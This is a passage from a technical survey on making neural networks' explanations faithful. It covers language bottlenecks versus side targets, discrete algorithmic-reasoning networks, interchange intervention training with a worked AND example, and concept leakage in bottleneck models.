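| Use of descriptions | Shapes, Andreas and colleagues | Text, Andreas and colleagues | Shapes, Mu and colleagues | Birds, Mu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 62 | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| Bottleneck | 70 | 76 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| Side target | 64 | 59 | 67.3 | 61.2 |

With shared layers, the side target matched the bottleneck on shapes, with a difference of 0.7 points that is within the margin of error. On birds, the side target was 7.2 points better, and the bottleneck did worse than using no language. Mu and colleagues had only 20 descriptions per species, and the sentences their bottleneck wrote contained factual errors, such as the wrong beak color. A network trained with a side target can still answer well when its sentences are bad, because it never uses them to answer. Mu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck's earlier success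 probably came from the effect of language on the encoder. However, they didn't repeat the text task, where the bottleneck's lead was 17 points, so the evidence for a side target comes only from images.

They also tried shuffling the descriptions between tasks. On birds this removed the benefit, and on shapes it did harm.

The bottleneck's sentences aren't especially good explanations either. Andreas and colleagues report that the sentences rarely matched the true descriptions, even when the answers were right. Sometimes "circle" was enough to rule out the wrong pictures, although the true description also gave the circle's position. In those cases the sentence affected the answer but gave only part of the correct reason. Supplying the true description raised accuracy on shapes from 70% to 78%, so some of the mistakes came from writing the sentence badly, and many of the rest came from applying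 it badly.

### A network whose state is the trace

The sorting network that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova examined in 2023 predicted a trace but apparently made little use of it, because its internal vectors carried other information from one cycle to the next. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), they prevent this by restricting what the network can carry over. After every cycle, each node and edge of the graph must be in one of a few predefined states, and the network is trained to match those states to the algorithm's trace. The network also carries over numbers such as path lengths, but nothing else, and it keeps them separate from the states. It can compare these numbers to find the smallest or largest, and it can copy, add or increment them, but it can't store other information in them.

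The design also restricts how nodes communicate. In an ordinary attention layer, a node takes a weighted average of its neighbors' messages, so the most relevant message tends to get diluted as the graph grows. If the right neighbor scores 5 points higher than each of the others before the softmax, it receives 91% of the weight among 16 neighbors but only 8% among 1,600. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova make each node take only the message of the single best neighbor, so additional neighbors don't dilute it. Forcing the result into a fixed state then removes small errors before they can build up over many steps.

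The networks were trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs with up to 1,600, using six problems including shortest paths and depth-first search. They got perfect scores, whether each problem had its own network or one network handled all six. Ordinary networks trained on traces had done badly on graphs only four times as large as those in training.

The trace of such a network is faithful in a strong sense, because the network computes each state from the previous ones and cannot run a different calculation outside the trace. One can also prove the network correct for inputs of any size, because a node's next state depends on a limited number of combinations of states and messages, which can all be checked.

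This approach is less general because someone has to write the full trace, and the algorithm has to fit the available states and operations. Other problems would need additional mechanisms, such as ways for different kinds of numbers to interact, which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave for future work. The network also doesn't determine when to stop, because the researchers run it for as many steps as the true algorithm takes.

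### Training on swapped states

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned activation patching, the faithfulness test that copies internal vectors between inputs, into a training method called interchange intervention training. The designer writes a small symbolic model of the task and decides which part of the network should correspond to each of its variables. Training then repeats three steps:

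1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the vector assigned to a variable V.
2. Run it on another input, the base, with the saved vector in place of its own.
3. Compare its answer with what the symbolic model gives for the base when V has its value from the source.

In the matrix with the circles and hexagons, V could be the rule for shapes. If the source is an XOR puzzle, the network should now choose the panel with only hexagons. Unlike an ordinary explanation loss, which rewards the network for reporting the rule, this loss rewards it for acting on the rule.

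Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network has to compute "A and B" from two inputs that are 0 or 1. It has two internal numbers:

h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B

h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B

The network answers "true" if h₁ and h₂ add up to more than 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. In the symbolic model, one variable holds A and the other holds B, and the designer assigns them to h₁ and h₂. In one swap, h₁ comes from the source A = 1, B = 0 and is 0.45, while h₂ comes from the base A = 1, B = 1 and is 0.55. The symbolic model has A = 1 from the source and B = 1 from the base, so the answer should be "true". But the sum is exactly 1, so the network answers "false". h₁ and h₂ each depend slightly on the wrong input. Of the 32 swaps, six go wrong in this way. A single training step on one of them corrected all six without changing the network's answers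 when nothing was swapped.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three larger tasks. One shows four handwritten digits in a square, where the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The others involve following commands in a grid world and judging how two sentences relate. They also used the same symbolic models to create side targets and extra training examples. Swapping gave the best results in all their experiments, both on held-out tests and in how closely the network's internals followed the symbolic model. Because the side targets came from the same symbolic models, this is the most direct evidence that an explanation can help a network more when the network has to use it.

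If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the symbolic model is guaranteed to describe how the network responds to these swaps. In practice the loss rarely reaches zero, and Geiger and colleagues report the share of successful swaps to show how far the description can be trusted. The result also depends on where the designer places each variable, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) points out in applying the method to people with type 1 diabetes.

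Even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee that the vector assigned to the rule stores the rule if the training inputs are flawed. In the two-feature network's training puzzles, the right candidate is always the darker one. If the vector instead stores which candidate is darker, copying it from an AND puzzle into an OR puzzle still moves the choice to the second candidate, as the symbolic model requires. No swap between such puzzles can distinguish the two features. The training set would need some puzzles in which the right candidate is lighter.

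### When the explanation leaves something out

A strict bottleneck can reach full accuracy only if the explanation contains everything in the input that bears on the answer. In the notation of information theory, this condition is

I(Y; X | C) = 0

which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X provides no further information about the answer Y. A puzzle generator can meet it by recording the contents of the panels along with the rules. A list that people write for photographs usually can't.

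Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how much accuracy a strict bottleneck loses when concepts are missing by cutting the list of bird concepts to 22. A network that answered only from those 22 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A second network, whose answer head also received 500 unlabeled numbers, identified 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well.

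Such a side channel normally lets a network neglect its concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for wrong answers after the true concepts have been inserted:

L_int = average of −log P(right answer | true concepts inserted, other numbers unchanged)

The answer head now does better if it attends to the places where true concepts appear. With this loss, correcting the concepts improved the network's answers. The two networks also shared, on average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, almost as many as two strict bottlenecks trained from different starting points (4.5). Without the added loss, they shared only 2.0.

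Espinosa Zarlenga calls this "benign leakage" and argues that researchers should encourage it when the concepts are incomplete. The accuracy figures are good evidence for this. His argument that the leaky network is no less interpretable is less convincing. It rests partly on the point that incomplete concepts can't fully explain a strict bottleneck's predictions either. Such concepts can't explain why the right answer is right, but they do determine what a strict bottleneck answers, at least if its scores are rounded, and someone who knows the concepts can work out that answer. The leaky network scored higher after several corrections than the strict one did with all 22 true concepts, so some of its correct answers must depend on the unlabeled numbers, which an explanation based on the concepts leaves out.

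A complete explanation can also be limiting if it describes a slow method. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained a network on answers alone in 2023, and it mostly sorted in parallel. A network whose state had to match the insertion-sort trace could never learn to do that. Swap training lets the designer constrain less of the computation. The symbolic model for the four digits specifies that the network must identify each digit and use one of them as a pointer, but not how it must recognize a handwritten 7.
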